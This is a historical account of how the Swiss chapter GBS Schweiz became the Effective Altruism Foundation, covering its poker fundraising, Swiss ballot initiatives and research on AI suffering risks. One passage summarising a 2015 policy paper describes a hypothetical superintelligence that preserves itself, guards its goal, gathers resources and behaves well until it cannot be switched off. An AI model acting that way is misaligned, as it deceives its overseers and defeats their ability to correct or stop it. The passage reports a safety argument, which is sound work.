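# How GBS Schweiz became the Effective Altruism Foundation, 2012 to 2016

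## From a secular humanist chapter to an effective altruism foundation

GBS Schweiz was the Swiss chapter of the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung (gbs), a German foundation for secular humanism. Between 2012 and 2016, a small group including the philosopher Adriano Mannino and the psychologist Lucius Caviola turned it into the main effective altruism organisation in the German-speaking countries. In 2015 the chapter handed its work and money to a new foundation in Basel, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). EAF ran three projects: Raising for Effective Giving (REG), which collected donations from poker professionals; Sentience Politics, which campaigned for animals through Swiss ballot initiatives; and the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which studied how to reduce future suffering, including suffering that advanced AI might cause. FRI changed its name to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)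 in 2020. EAF has been in formal liquidation since 16 December 2024, according to its website.

### Effective altruism and the gbs

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Caviola describes its central question as how a person should use a limited amount of money or time to do the most good. Its followers compare charities by what each franc or euro achieves, and many promise a fixed part of their income to the charities that come out best. Georg von Schnurbein, in *Effektiver Altruismus als philosophische Ethik und soziale Bewegung*, cites a 2020 estimate that Germans gave about 11.3 million euros by EA criteria, roughly 0.1 per cent of a donations market of 11.7 billion euros.

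The German humanists of the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung (gbs) explained the idea to their supporters on a web page, *Effektiver Altruismus*, most of which dates from 2014. The page uses an argument from the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. A man walks past a pond and sees a child drowning. He can wade in without danger, but he will ruin a suit that cost 500 euros. Most people would wade in, so they value the child's life above 500 euros of private luxury. The gbs concluded that anyone who judges this way at the pond contradicts himself if he judges differently when a charity asks for money. This follows only if donations save lives at a similar price, so the page relies heavily on GiveWell, an American charity evaluator. According to the gbs, GiveWell had found no evidence that many aid programmes work, and had found some charities to be several orders of magnitude more effective than others.

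None of this was an obvious interest for a foundation of its kind. According to the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung's chronology, the businessman Herbert Steffen and the philosopher Michael Schmidt-Salomon first discussed setting up a humanist foundation on 3 January 2004, and it was legally recognised by 15 April. Its stated aim was to promote "evolutionary humanism", a view of human beings that starts from science and does without religion. Much of its public work was criticism of the churches. In September 2011, Schmidt-Salomon gave one of the main speeches at a demonstration in Berlin, where around 15,000 people marched against Pope Benedict XVI's visit.

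Animals became part of the programme by a different route. On 3 June 2011, the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung (gbs) gave its ethics prize of 10,000 euros to Singer and the Italian philosopher Paola Cavalieri, according to its *Tätigkeitsbericht 2011* (activity report). The two had started the Great Ape Project, which demands rights to life, personal freedom and bodily integrity for great apes. Disability organisations protested because they regarded Singer's ethics as hostile to disabled people, and the German government's commissioner for disabled people tried unsuccessfully to keep the ceremony out of the National Library in Frankfurt. The gbs defended the award and relaunched the Great Ape Project in the German-speaking countries that August, with one of its advisers, Colin Goldner, as coordinator. It called the project a showcase project of the international animal rights movement.

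Singer had also founded The Life You Can Save, an EA organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income. A gbs member who took an interest in him would have come across both animal rights and effective giving. The day after the prize ceremony, Singer took part in a public discussion at Frankfurt University chaired by Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher of mind and gbs adviser. Metzinger joined the first board of EAF four years later.

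### The founders

The founding date of GBS Schweiz is uncertain. The Effective Altruism Foundation's transparency page, the fullest account of the succession, describes the chapter as an association (*Verein*) in Basel but doesn't give a founding date or name the founders. The gbs's chronology for 2011 mentions its Austrian chapter several times but no Swiss chapter between January and November. The Swiss freethinkers organised Denkfest, a secular festival in Zurich that September, with support from the German foundation. This suggests that GBS Schweiz started in late 2011 or later, though the chronology could easily have left out a small new chapter. The published activity reports and accounts of GBS Schweiz begin with 2013, so it existed by then at the latest. Caviola was already speaking on effective altruism at the University of St. Gallen in 2012.

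Who founded it is hardly clearer, because the people involved, or their later organisations, have described them as founders of the successor bodies. The evidence is strongest for Mannino. The *EA Newsletter* (2017), a bulletin for the international movement, called him EAF's co-founder. *Adriano Mannino*, a page published by the Parmenides Foundation, a Munich research institute, credits him with co-founding and leading three non-profit organisations, in human rights, animal rights and AI safety. The page does not name them, but the fields fit the group's projects well. Mannino studied philosophy and law in Bern and Zurich, and in 2012 he was publishing on animals and nature in an Italian antispeciesist journal. He also did much of the public speaking. The same page lists talks on effective altruism at the University of Basel, at Google and at ETH Zurich, where his talk was billed as showing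 how scientific thinking can save 10,000 lives.

Caviola calls himself co-founder and former director of EAF. An older version of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page also lists him as a co-founder of CLR (that is, FRI). Jonas Vollmer, who held degrees in medicine and economics, co-founded CLR in 2013 and later led it as co-executive director. According to the same page, he played a key part in establishing the EA community in continental Europe. EAF's records list him as a board member from 2015.

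Lukas Gloor's role is less clear. Accounts of the group often place him beside Mannino at its head. The Foundational Research Institute's *Annual Financial Statement 2016*, which EAF issued, lists Gloor as president of EAF's board in June 2017 and Vollmer as vice-president, both with terms from 2015. Gloor's term is for his seat on the board, and he may have become president later; the documents don't give a date. He also co-wrote EAF's 2015 policy paper on artificial intelligence with five others, including Mannino, Metzinger and David Althaus, a later president of the foundation. None of these documents calls Gloor a founder of GBS Schweiz or EAF, or shows what he did before 2015.

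### From club to hub

EAF's summary of 2014 describes activities much like those of a student society. At the University of Basel, a group called *frei denken uni basel* ("free thinking, University of Basel"), a name still drawn from the freethought movement, held 20 talks and meetups. Two groups called THINK, at St. Gallen and Bern, held another 20 between them. The association also ran six networking meetups, two three-day camps and several talks at other universities, and its staff followed up individually with people who had shown an interest in EA. The talks were an easy way to reach new people, some of whom presumably became colleagues through the conversations and camps.

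GBS Schweiz kept its secular connections during this period. In 2014 it co-organised Denkfest, the festival that the freethinkers had run in 2011, published around 70 blog posts and founded an advisory board. One later post, GBS Schweiz's *The ethics of impact* (2015), had first appeared on the *Huffington Post*, so it is better evidence of what the editors wanted readers to see than of the group's own thinking. It starts from the premise that conscious experience is what makes anything else matter. If some experiences are so bad that a person would do anything to escape them, it argues, then preventing them has an urgency that economic growth or museum collections lack. It also argues that money should go where it helps the largest number of beings and that, since many animals can suffer intensely, their treatment in the food industry is a central moral problem of the age. The post combines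 effective altruism with concern for animals and priority for intense suffering, as the group's projects did.

Research had a smaller place. GBS Schweiz worked with FRI and published on two platforms, FRI's own website and a blog called Crucial Considerations.

The association was useful even to people with no interest in its talks, because its charitable status in Switzerland let them deduct gifts that would end up abroad. Donors could give to its effective altruism project and say which foreign EA charity they wanted to support. The board then passed the money on, and in 2014 it was able to follow every such request. EAF continued the service without charge. In *Our plans for 2017*, EAF estimated that the tax savings came to a six-digit sum each year, which donors often gave away too.

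Tax status also explains an oddity in the early paperwork. The group had a second association in Basel, Effective Altruism Switzerland (EACH), and EACH obtained its tax-deductible status a little earlier than GBS Schweiz. Some large early donations therefore went to EACH, which then also employed some of the staff, and both associations paid for the same projects. In 2014 nearly 23% of the group's money ran through EACH. (The Effective Altruism Switzerland that organises local groups today is a later body with the same name and abbreviation.)

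Meanwhile, GBS Schweiz and its parent foundation, the gbs, had launched a joint effective altruism project, whose stated aims were to make effective giving known and to build a movement. It supported GiveWell and four charities against poverty and disease: two deworming programmes, the bednet distributor Against Malaria Foundation, and GiveDirectly, which sends cash to very poor households in Kenya and Uganda. It also supported Animal Charity Evaluators, the animal movement's counterpart to GiveWell. According to the project's page, a gift of 200 euros could protect several hundred children from worm diseases. The page also recommended "meta-donations", gifts that pay for staff at organisations which raise further money or seek political change. By that reasoning, a franc spent on GBS Schweiz might do more good than a franc spent on medicine, but the argument served the organisation's own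 interests and depended on the extra money being raised. The gbs listed the Great Ape Project and Sentience Politics as projects from its own ranks that were probably very effective.

### The succession of 2015

A founding charter dated 24 July 2015 created the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) as a new legal person, though accounts of the group often say that GBS Schweiz renamed itself. The *EA Newsletter* (2015) announced nearly three months later, on 12 October 2015, that GBS Switzerland "is rebranding" as the Effective Altruism Foundation and setting up a new hub in Berlin. GBS Schweiz was an association and so belonged to its members, whose fees still provided 7% of its income in 2013, whereas a foundation has assets, a purpose and a board but no members.

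In November 2015 GBS Schweiz transferred all its activities and funds to EAF. It has been inactive since then but did not dissolve. EACH dissolved on 15 December. The gbs, the German parent, kept collecting donations for the joint project until the end of 2017, when it handed the whole project to EAF. It announced that any stray donations would go to the Great Ape Project.

Neither the newsletter nor EAF's transparency page explains the new name, and the gbs says only that EAF grew out of its Swiss chapter. A likely reason for the change is that by 2015 the chapter's main activities had little to do with criticising religion, and being named after Giordano Bruno, a sixteenth-century heretic, did little to help it attract donors and staff from the international EA movement. This is an inference, though the charter gives it some support.

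The purpose clause commits EAF to improving the lives of as many sentient beings as possible, as thoroughly as possible, using scientific methods. It describes the foundation as a think tank on effective ethical action and lists four fields: evidence-based work against poverty, the reduction of animal suffering, international cooperation and stability, and a responsible approach to future technologies. It also includes promoting effective altruism as a philosophy and a movement. The clause does not mention humanism, secularism or religion, yet its opening sentence in German is almost word for word the definition of effective altruism on the gbs's web page, including the phrase *möglichst vieler empfindungsfähiger Wesen*, "of as many sentient beings as possible". The Swiss group shared this wording, which brings animals into the definition, with the humanists. Caviola's definition mentions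 only benefiting others.

The charter included FRI's subject from the start by mentioning future technologies, the last of its four fields. Funding shows that the subject quickly became a higher priority.

### The accounts, 2013 to 2016

In 2013, about 70% of spending went to grants to other organisations, about 25% to Sentience Politics, and the remaining 5% or so to everything else. The figures from 2014 on can be compared more closely.

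| CHF | 2014, funds allocated | 2015, expenses | 2016, donations received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research (from 2015: FRI) | 29,204 | 72,261 | 491,016 |
| REG | 47,812 | 75,166 | 203,694 |
| Sentience Politics | 112,524 | 112,431 | 225,317 |
| Outreach (2014: movement building and operations) | 110,894 | 131,413 | 330,264 |
| Grants to other charities | 494,935 | 728,067 | not included |
| Total | 795,369 | 1,119,338 | 1,250,293 |
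| Research as a share of the group's own projects | 10% | 18% | 39% |

Grants made up 62% of the total in 2014 and 65% in 2015. Most of this was donors' money being passed on to recipients the donors had largely chosen, so it is weak evidence of the priorities of the people in Basel. In the 2015 accounts, the new foundation appears almost purely as a grantmaker. It made grants of CHF 414,683 and had no project costs, while the two old associations continued to pay for the projects.

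Excluding grants, the group spent about CHF 300,000 in 2014 and CHF 391,000 in 2015. Research grew from about 10% of this spending to about 18%. Sentience Politics spent nearly the same amount in both years, so its share fell from 37% to 29%.

The jump to 39% in 2016 needs to be read carefully, because the 2016 figure is income and the earlier ones are spending. FRI spent far less than it took in. Its own statement shows CHF 565,148 in donations, including some money EAF booked outside the two main categories of donation, against operating expenses of CHF 245,154. Payroll came to CHF 105,020, and travel and accommodation together came to more than half that amount. The year ended with a surplus of CHF 315,703, enough to cover more than another year's costs at the same rate. If EAF's other three projects spent everything they received, FRI's share of spending in 2016 was about 22%, only a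 little above the year before. FRI's spending still more than tripled, but the 39% figure reflects EAF's preparations for later work more than its activity that year.

In 2016 FRI received far more from EAF's unconditional donations than from donations earmarked for it. Donors who named a project gave EAF CHF 372,375, of which FRI got 14%, while REG and Sentience Politics each got about 36%. EAF received a further CHF 877,918 without conditions, and FRI got CHF 438,622 of this, almost exactly half. EAF explained that it had weighed donors' interests and preferences together with the board's judgement of each project's effectiveness and room for more funding. Donors who gave without conditions may well have sympathised with research, but the board made the final decision.

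The money EAF raised for outside charities was divided differently again. Of the $586,400 raised from January to September 2016, 70% went to global poverty, 15% to animals and 14% to AI safety. A supporter who knew EAF mainly as a convenient way to give to malaria charities would have had a poor idea of its leaders' priorities.

### Berlin and the end of Mannino's leadership

EAF opened its new headquarters in Berlin in 2016 and grew from 13 to more than 25 full-time equivalent employees that year. The staff appear to have earned little. In 2015 the group spent under CHF 400,000 on all four areas of its own work, which would be about CHF 30,000 for each of 13 posts even if all of it had gone to salaries, though some of the 13 may have joined late that year. In May 2016 more than 300 people attended a Sentience Politics conference in Berlin on strategies against suffering, and in October more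 than 250 attended EAGxBerlin, which EAF called the largest EA conference in continental Europe. The group also submitted three Swiss ballot initiatives, including one to make Zurich give 1% of its budget to effective charities.

The growth caused problems, and EAF published a list of its mistakes alongside its plans for 2017. It had put too few resources into organising EAGxBerlin, and it had planned a poverty conference in Geneva that it should have known it could not staff, then dropped it. It had taken too long to answer requests, especially from people who wanted advice on donations. A petition in Berlin started several months late because nobody at Sentience Politics clearly had the authority to decide. Other mistakes were more serious. EAF had lacked the means to set goals and measure whether it met them, although it asked other charities for evidence. It had not properly explained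 some strategic decisions, such as the rapid expansion of Sentience Politics abroad. It had also taken on too many projects, so its policy paper on poverty came out late.

EAF's remedy was to narrow the team's work to a few core areas. These seem to have been outreach and FRI, which EAF said in the same document would probably receive most unrestricted donations in 2017. It said Sentience Politics would not grow much further and asked donors who wanted to support it to say so when giving. EAF also mentioned a "recent leadership change" and an internal review that might alter the strategy of some projects, without saying who had left or why.

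On 5 January 2017 the *EA Newsletter* reported that Mannino had resigned from EAF's board and would work on his own projects. It gave no reason either. His departure was very probably all or part of the leadership change. By June the board had eight unpaid members, with Gloor as president. Three had joined that year: Max Daniel, Tobias Baumann and Caspar Oesterheld, who had been a researcher at FRI since 2016.

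## Poker fundraising and ballot initiatives

Mannino helped start REG, the poker fundraising project, two and a half years before he left EAF's board. He had found the general public a difficult audience, because calling some charities especially effective implies that others are less so. In *Poker Players Use Science To Effectively Give To Charities*, a report for American public radio, Jacob Goldstein (2014) describes how newspapers criticised the ranking and argued for praising all altruism alike. Poker professionals, by contrast, had money and were used to ranking things.

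Liv Boeree, a British poker player who had once won a prize of $1.6 million, and other professionals had been asking each other at tournaments what they contributed to the world. Mutual friends put her in touch with Mannino, and a dinner with him in Switzerland convinced her. In July 2014 Boeree, Igor Kurganov, Philipp Gruissem and the Swiss group launched REG at the World Series of Poker in Las Vegas. About 50 professionals joined within months, according to the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung.

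Sources differ on who founded REG. The EA Forum's *Raising for Effective Giving* lists Boeree, Kurganov, Gruissem and a fourth player, Stefan Huber, but nobody from the Swiss group. Goldstein includes Mannino, and the gbs says that its Swiss chapter founded REG with the players. The financial accounts for 2014 support a large Swiss role, since GBS Schweiz and its sister association EACH paid REG's costs.

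### The pledge and expected value

Members promised at least 2% of their winnings and wore a patch with REG's initials when they played. Martin Jacobson wore one when he won the main event of the World Series of Poker that November. He gave $250,000 of his $10 million prize through REG, slightly more than the pledge required. REG recommended a short list of charities, chosen mainly by how much money each needed to save one life. The list included charities that provided deworming and malaria nets, and left out the biggest and best-known charities.

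The gbs thought poker players would be receptive to this because they already reasoned in expected value, the average of a decision's possible results, weighted by their probability. Suppose a player must pay $100 for a 40% chance at a pot of $300. The expected return is $120, so the call gains $20 on average, even though it loses more often than it wins. By the same arithmetic, a donation with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has the same expected value as one certain to save ten.

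This way of thinking also allowed for speculative causes such as AI safety. But donors to AI research may never find out whether their money helped, whereas poker players see the results of thousands of hands and can correct a bad estimate. In *My Cause Selection*, the American donor Michael Dickens (2015) took this lack of feedback seriously but still concluded that such causes deserved support because the future matters so much.

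Some people objected that mathematics has no place in decisions about lives, and Boeree replied that ignoring it only leads to bad decisions. Her answer works well for comparing two charities that both prevent malaria, but less well for comparing a child's life with better conditions for hens. REG's donors soon supported animal charities too.

### The reply to Dan Colman

A poker player, Dan Colman, raised a more awkward objection. He won the One Drop, a major tournament, in the summer of 2014, left without giving interviews and then explained himself in a blog post. He wrote that professional poker was so stressful he would never recommend it, and that the losers lost far more than the winners won, much of it money they couldn't afford to lose. He felt conflicted because he profited from a game that "targets peoples weaknesses".

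GBS Schweiz's *Helping people through poker* (2014), which first appeared on REG's website, fully conceded that poker harms the players who lose, but argued that every career harms someone. It gave the example of a charity that buys computers, which supports working conditions close to slavery and contributes to climate change through its emissions. Few people conclude that such a charity does more harm than good, and the paper argued that people should likewise be judged by whether they help more than they harm. It also argued that other careers with the same earning power were probably no less stressful, and that many players would find it harder to succeed in them.

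The central argument was replaceability. If one professional had not won the money, someone else would have, so much of the harm would have happened anyway, and the other winner would have been less likely to give to an effective charity. GBS Schweiz admitted that each additional professional makes the game a little more attractive to newcomers, but pointed out that successful players can also warn people about it. It argued that if Colman wanted to reduce the harm, he should take every interview, talk about the dangers and encourage others to donate.

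The argument is fairly strong for a tournament like Colman's. The entry fees make up the prize, and his rivals would have lost theirs whoever won. It is weaker for cash games, where a professional can look for weak opponents and keep playing while they lose. If he stays away, other professionals win some of the money he would have won, but amateurs keep the rest. REG also affected more than one player's decision. It gave professionals a public reputation for generosity, which may have made the career more attractive.

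The comparison with a charity's computers also leaves out part of Colman's complaint. Unlike the charity, a poker player earns his income from the people he harms. Giving the winnings to a good cause will not change the mind of someone who thinks it wrong to exploit a gambler's weakness.

Under the pledge, a player who wins $100,000 can give as little as $2,000, while his opponents lose $100,000. The defence therefore depends on how much good a small donation does. GBS Schweiz claimed that $500 a year protects 1,000 children from parasitic worms, improves their health and school attendance, saves some of their lives and raises their later earnings by 23%.

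Fifty cents per child is a plausible price, because the pills are cheap and schools give them to every child. Many of the 1,000 children would therefore have few worms or none, and the benefits of deworming are now disputed. A Cochrane review of the trials, updated in 2019, concluded that mass deworming does not appear to improve children's height, school performance or survival, and that the evidence on attendance was inconsistent. But a 2021 follow-up of a Kenyan trial found that people who had received extra years of treatment as children earned about 13% more per hour two decades later. GiveWell removed deworming charities from its list of top charities in 2022 because it was too uncertain about the size of the benefit, though it still thought the expected value could be high. A donor today could say that $500 buys about 1,000 treatments with some chance of a large long-term benefit.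 The donation may still be worthwhile, but this claim is much weaker than the one GBS Schweiz made to Colman.

### What REG raised

The surviving figures for REG measure slightly different things. Dickens compiled the 2014 and 2015 figures from REG's quarterly reports, and EAF published the later ones.

| Period | Money raised | REG's costs |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2014 | $407,000, including $144,000 for GBS Schweiz | $52,318 |
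| January to June 2015 | $210,000, including $34,000 for GBS Schweiz | CHF 75,166 for the whole year |
| 2017 | just over $1 million, before a year-end matching drive | no separate figure |
| 2018 | $5.16 million that donors would not otherwise have given | $68,505 |

In 2014, REG spent $52,318 and raised $263,000 for charities other than its parent organisation, GBS Schweiz, or about $5 for every dollar spent. Dickens cites a ratio of 10 to 1 for that year, but on these figures the ratio is below 8 to 1 even with the gifts to GBS Schweiz included. EAF later excluded such gifts from its own statistics.

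Some of the donors might have given anyway. Dickens thought this was a smaller problem for REG than for Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge 10% of their income and attracts many who already planned to give. Most poker players had no previous connection with effective altruism, so any earlier donations had probably gone to less effective charities.

He was more worried about where the money went. He valued a dollar to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on AI safety, at a full dollar, and a dollar to most poverty charities at ten cents. On this scale, REG's first four quarters produced only about $1.50 of value for each dollar spent, and a third of that came from $53,000 that donors gave to MIRI in the spring of 2015. The result depends heavily on his weights, but a second set that favoured animal charities gave nearly the same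 ratio. He decided to give his whole donation budget for 2015 to REG.

The clearest figures for 2016 cover nine months of all EAF's fundraising. The Effective Altruism Foundation reported a total of $586,400, of which $409,550 went to global poverty, $90,200 to animals, $82,450 to AI safety and $4,200 to effective altruism outreach. EAF did not separate REG's donations from those of people who only used its tax-deduction service, and it did not name the AI organisations.

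The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Annual Review 2017* reports that about 5% of the money from the tax service went to AI safety and organisations that support other charities. If that was also true in 2016, the service could have supplied at most about $29,000 of that year's AI money, and most of the rest probably came through REG. MIRI is the most likely recipient. It had received REG money in 2015, and in 2017 the gambling site PokerStars, in partnership with REG, gave about $230,000 to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University.

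The largest sums came from matching drives, in which rich players promise to match other people's donations. A drive by Dan Smith and Martin Crowley at the end of 2016 raised $1.7 million, the *EA Newsletter* reported, most of it for charities that GiveWell recommended. In 2018 the Double Up Drive raised $5.4 million, of which the Effective Altruism Foundation (2019) credited $3.25 million to REG. The foundation counted all of the matching money, because the players who provided it had learned about effective altruism through REG. It estimated how much each donor of $10,000 or more would have given anyway, and applied the average to the smaller donors.

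According to EAF, REG raised about $75 for every dollar it spent in 2018. The ratio overstates REG's cost-effectiveness, because by then its staff mostly looked after donors they had recruited in earlier, more expensive years. It also leaves out what the staff could have earned and donated in other jobs, which EAF estimated at $150,000.

REG had hoped to grow well beyond poker. Dickens's *More on REG's Room for More Funding* (2015) reports a staff member's estimate that, by late 2015, about 70% of high-earning poker players had already heard of REG. REG was trying daily fantasy sports, in which people bet on imaginary teams of real athletes, and was considering tennis and video games. A commenter doubted this would work, because fantasy sports players had no public image to look after and often worked alone. Ruairi Donnelly, REG's director, replied that REG had spent little time on the idea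 and that he was more excited about trading and finance.

In 2017 EAF concluded that the poker model was hard to apply to other industries. It tried raising money from cryptocurrency investors and wealthy Germans in 2018, but won no major donations and gave up. By then it also believed that its staff would do more good by researching the worst risks from AI. In *Our plans for 2019* (2018), EAF still expected REG to raise several million dollars a year but made expanding it a low priority. REG had raised more than $14 million by July 2020, according to Wikipedia's article *Igor Kurganov*.

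### Ballot initiatives

REG depended on a few rich donors, while the group's work in Swiss politics used popular initiatives, which allow citizens to force a binding public vote. At the national level, a committee has 18 months to collect 100,000 valid signatures for a change to the constitution. The government and parliament then make a recommendation and may offer a milder counter-proposal. To pass, the change needs a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. Cantons and cities have their own initiatives, which usually need only a few thousand signatures and a simple majority.

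Sentience Politics, which became independent in 2017, used ballot initiatives to campaign for animals. EAF counted five initiatives in the project's first three years, and itself ran a sixth, on development aid in Zurich.

| Initiative | Demand | Filed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canteens, Zurich | more plant-based meals in public canteens | by 2015 | about 60% voted for environmentally friendly food in November 2017 |
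| Canteens, Basel | the same | by 2015 | EAF expected a vote in 2017 but reported no result that year |
| Canteens, Lucerne | the same | 2016 | EAF expected a vote in 2018 or 2019 |
| Primates, Basel | basic rights for non-human primates | 2016 | about 75% voted against in February 2022 |
| 1% initiative, Zurich (EAF) | 1% of the city's budget for effective charities | 2016 | about 70% voted for a smaller counter-proposal in November 2019 |
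| Factory farming, national | an end to factory farming | 2019 | about 63% voted against in September 2022 |

The gbs argued that the canteen initiatives were probably effective because changing a menu prevents a great deal of suffering for little effort, and because the campaigns attracted media attention. This was a reasonable guess, but the gbs did not estimate how many animals a successful vote would spare. EAF called the Zurich vote its first major success at the ballot box and described environmentally friendly food as "therefore animal-friendly". That does not always follow, because a canteen that replaces beef with chicken lowers its emissions, but more animals die for the same amount of meat.

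The primate initiative in Basel demanded a right to life and to bodily and mental integrity for primates, much as the Great Ape Project had done. The cantonal parliament declared it invalid, saying it conflicted with federal law. The Federal Supreme Court allowed the vote in 2020 but held that the new rights would bind only the canton's own authorities. Basel's zoo and drug companies are private, so even a victory would have changed little for any living primate, though supporters could answer that the principle mattered more. Sentience Politics argued at the time that animal advocates should focus on antispeciesism rather than veganism. Antispeciesism is the view that species alone is no reason to give a being's interests less weight.

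The 1% initiative called for far more money than REG ever raised. The *EA Newsletter* put its potential value at $90 million a year. EAF's policy paper on development aid, meant to make the political case for the initiative, came out only in the second quarter of 2017, after the initiative had gone to the city. The counter-proposal that voters approved allowed up to about CHF 8 million a year and directed the city to consider evidence of effectiveness. The amount was less than a tenth of the original demand, but it was public money that would recur every year.

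Sentience Politics had aimed for a national vote from the start. EAF's plans for 2017 described a right of all animals not to live in conditions that systematically ignore their basic needs. The initiative's final text gave farmers up to 25 years to meet standards at least as strict as those of Swiss organic farming in 2018, and also applied to imported animal products. The government objected that Swiss law already protected farm animals well, that the import rules would conflict with trade agreements and that food would become more expensive. Supporters replied that the law still allowed 18,000 laying hens on one farm. Basel-Stadt was the only canton to vote in favour.

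## Research on suffering risks from AI

While Sentience Politics campaigned for existing animals, the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) was concerned with future minds, including artificial ones, which might one day far outnumber the animals on Earth. FRI took many of its ideas on this subject from Brian Tomasik, an American who worked at Microsoft and had been writing about suffering for years.

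Tomasik put a collection of essays on utilitarianism online in June 2006, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. Utilitarians judge actions by how much happiness and suffering they cause. In 2008 he renamed the collection "Essays on Reducing Suffering". On 11 July 2013 he started a Facebook poll to name an institute that would study future suffering. FRI began that month, and in October he left Microsoft to concentrate on research.

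Tomasik's co-founders included Vollmer and Caviola from the Swiss group. Tomasik seems to have supplied many of the early ideas, and the Basel group provided money and staff.

### The discussion paper of 2015

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with dangerous technologies, announced its first grants for AI safety. One went to Kaj Sotala to study whether AI systems could learn concepts the way humans do. This was ordinary AI safety research and not specifically about suffering. Sotala had earlier worked for MIRI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical future suffering and superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*. The FRI timeline places him at FRI, but Issa Rice compiled it years later, so Sotala may have joined after the grant.

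EAF presented its views on AI to the German-speaking public on 12 November 2015, less than four months after its founding charter. Metzinger wrote its discussion paper with five others. The paper lists Mannino as co-president and Gloor as a research associate, so Gloor must have become president later.

*Künstliche Intelligenz* (Mannino, Althaus and colleagues, 2015) cited an estimate that 47% of American jobs would very probably be automatable within 10 to 20 years. This was an estimate of what machines could do, not a forecast of job losses, and a 2016 OECD study that looked at tasks instead of whole occupations put the share at 9%. The 2015 paper acknowledged that similar forecasts had failed before, but still argued that governments should prepare. It suggested examining a basic income or a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose earnings fall below a set level.

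The longer-term danger was superintelligence, AI better than humans at everything, including science and social skills. The authors argued that such a system would pursue whatever goal its builders had given it, deliberately or not. Almost any goal gives an agent reason to protect itself, keep its goal unchanged and gather resources. If the goal gave no weight to beings that can suffer, the system would cause death and suffering wherever this served the goal. Switching it off might not work, because it could behave well until nobody was able to stop it. They considered it defensible to rank these risks above global warming.

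The chapter on artificial consciousness was closest to FRI's own work. Metzinger had proposed that a machine can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself, represents frustrated preferences within that model, and cannot recognise the model as a model, so that its distress feels real. The chapter reported broad agreement among experts that computers built like brains could be conscious, but much less agreement about other machines. It recommended that ethics committees supervise research on brain-like systems, as they do animal experiments, and that researchers avoid or delay creating machines that could suffer.

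Mannino and colleagues also made more conventional recommendations: public money for safety research, laws requiring predictable and transparent systems, and an international research programme modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory. They opposed a ban on all risky research because it would drive the work to countries with lower standards. They also recommended four organisations that were informing people about the risks, including EAF.

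Eight professors, most of them in AI or computing, endorsed the main points. Their endorsement gave the new foundation some credibility, but it does not show that they shared its particular concern about suffering. An English version, the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2015), followed in December. EAF has since marked it as outdated.

### Suffering-focused ethics

A reader could accept most of the discussion paper without holding any unusual moral view. FRI's own priorities depended more on suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that give the prevention of suffering primary or special weight. The main statement is *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (August 2016), which offers four intuitions, any one of which would give a reader some reason to prioritize preventing suffering. Some later listings name only Gloor as its author, but *Superintelligence as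 a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) credits Gloor and Mannino.

It opens with a thought experiment about two planets. One has 1,000 beings living in misery, and the other is empty. A traveller with time for only one trip could either give the 1,000 the means to live happily or fill the empty planet with a million new, happy beings. Many people would help the 1,000. They seem to care more about making existing people happy than about creating happy people, yet they would think preventing the creation of miserable people is just as important as helping those who already exist.

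Another choice is between dying painlessly now and enduring a week of the worst possible torture, followed by forty years of bliss in a virtual world. Someone who refuses the torture apparently thinks no amount of pleasure makes up for it. According to the essay, some people would accept the torture. But they would do so for their own later reward, which does not show that one person's bliss can justify another person's torture.

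The third intuition is that happiness consists in the absence of suffering, as Buddhists and Epicureans have taught. In one example, a thousand monks are meditating in perfect contentment in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes, and releasing a harmless drug would make them euphoric until then. Most people would see no great urgency in releasing it, but turning the mild pain of a thousand people into agony would plainly be terrible. A critic could reply that people favour whatever state the monks are already in, and would object to taking euphoria away from them. Gloor and Mannino accept that this weakens the example but think the monks would still be fine without the euphoria.

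The last intuition concerns diminishing returns. Extra happiness seems to matter less as the total grows, but another life of torture seems just as bad however many there already are. Many people, for example, would prefer a world of ten billion perfectly happy people to one with a billion times as many people whose lives are worth living but include some severe suffering.

Each intuition is hard to turn into a consistent theory. If creating happy people is morally neutral, then adding a very happy child and adding a fairly happy one are both neutral, and it is hard to explain why the first is better. If suffering above some threshold outweighs any amount of happiness, then a tiny difference in pain at the threshold makes an enormous moral difference.

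The best-known objection is to negative utilitarianism, the strictest of these views, under which only reducing suffering matters. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. A negative utilitarian ruler would apparently have a duty to use it, because that would prevent all future suffering. FRI replied that most suffering-focused views also value other things, and that its own work should be non-violent and cooperative. This is a good reason not to expect such behaviour from FRI, but it doesn't answer the objection for someone who holds the strict view.

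### The argument for giving s-risks priority

In September 2016 Althaus and Gloor applied this outlook to the distant future in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, which they revised in 2019. They objected that people who think about humanity's future usually consider only extinction or utopia, when a civilisation could also survive and contain terrible suffering. They called this possibility a suffering risk, or s-risk, and credited Tomasik with essentially coining the term.

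Sotala and Gloor's argument starts from the possibility that humans or machines will colonise space and create vastly more minds than have ever lived. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a million of these suffered badly, that would be 10¹⁹ beings, around a billion times the present human population. The estimate assumes that minds can run on computers and that somebody builds them on this scale; otherwise, the numbers are far smaller.

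A very bad outcome can matter more than a milder but more likely one. In an invented example, a 1% chance of 1,000 units of suffering amounts to 10 units of expected suffering, while a 20% chance of 10 units amounts to only 2. Someone who wants to reduce expected suffering should therefore focus more on the first, if both are equally easy to prevent.

Althaus and Gloor did not give a probability for s-risks, but they argued that suffering could arise in many ways, so the chance of at least one may be fairly high even if each is improbable. If there were ten independent routes with a 1% chance each, again invented numbers, the combined chance would be almost 10%. The real routes are not independent, because most of them require both artificial minds that can suffer and a civilisation that spreads through space. If either is impossible, so are most of the routes.

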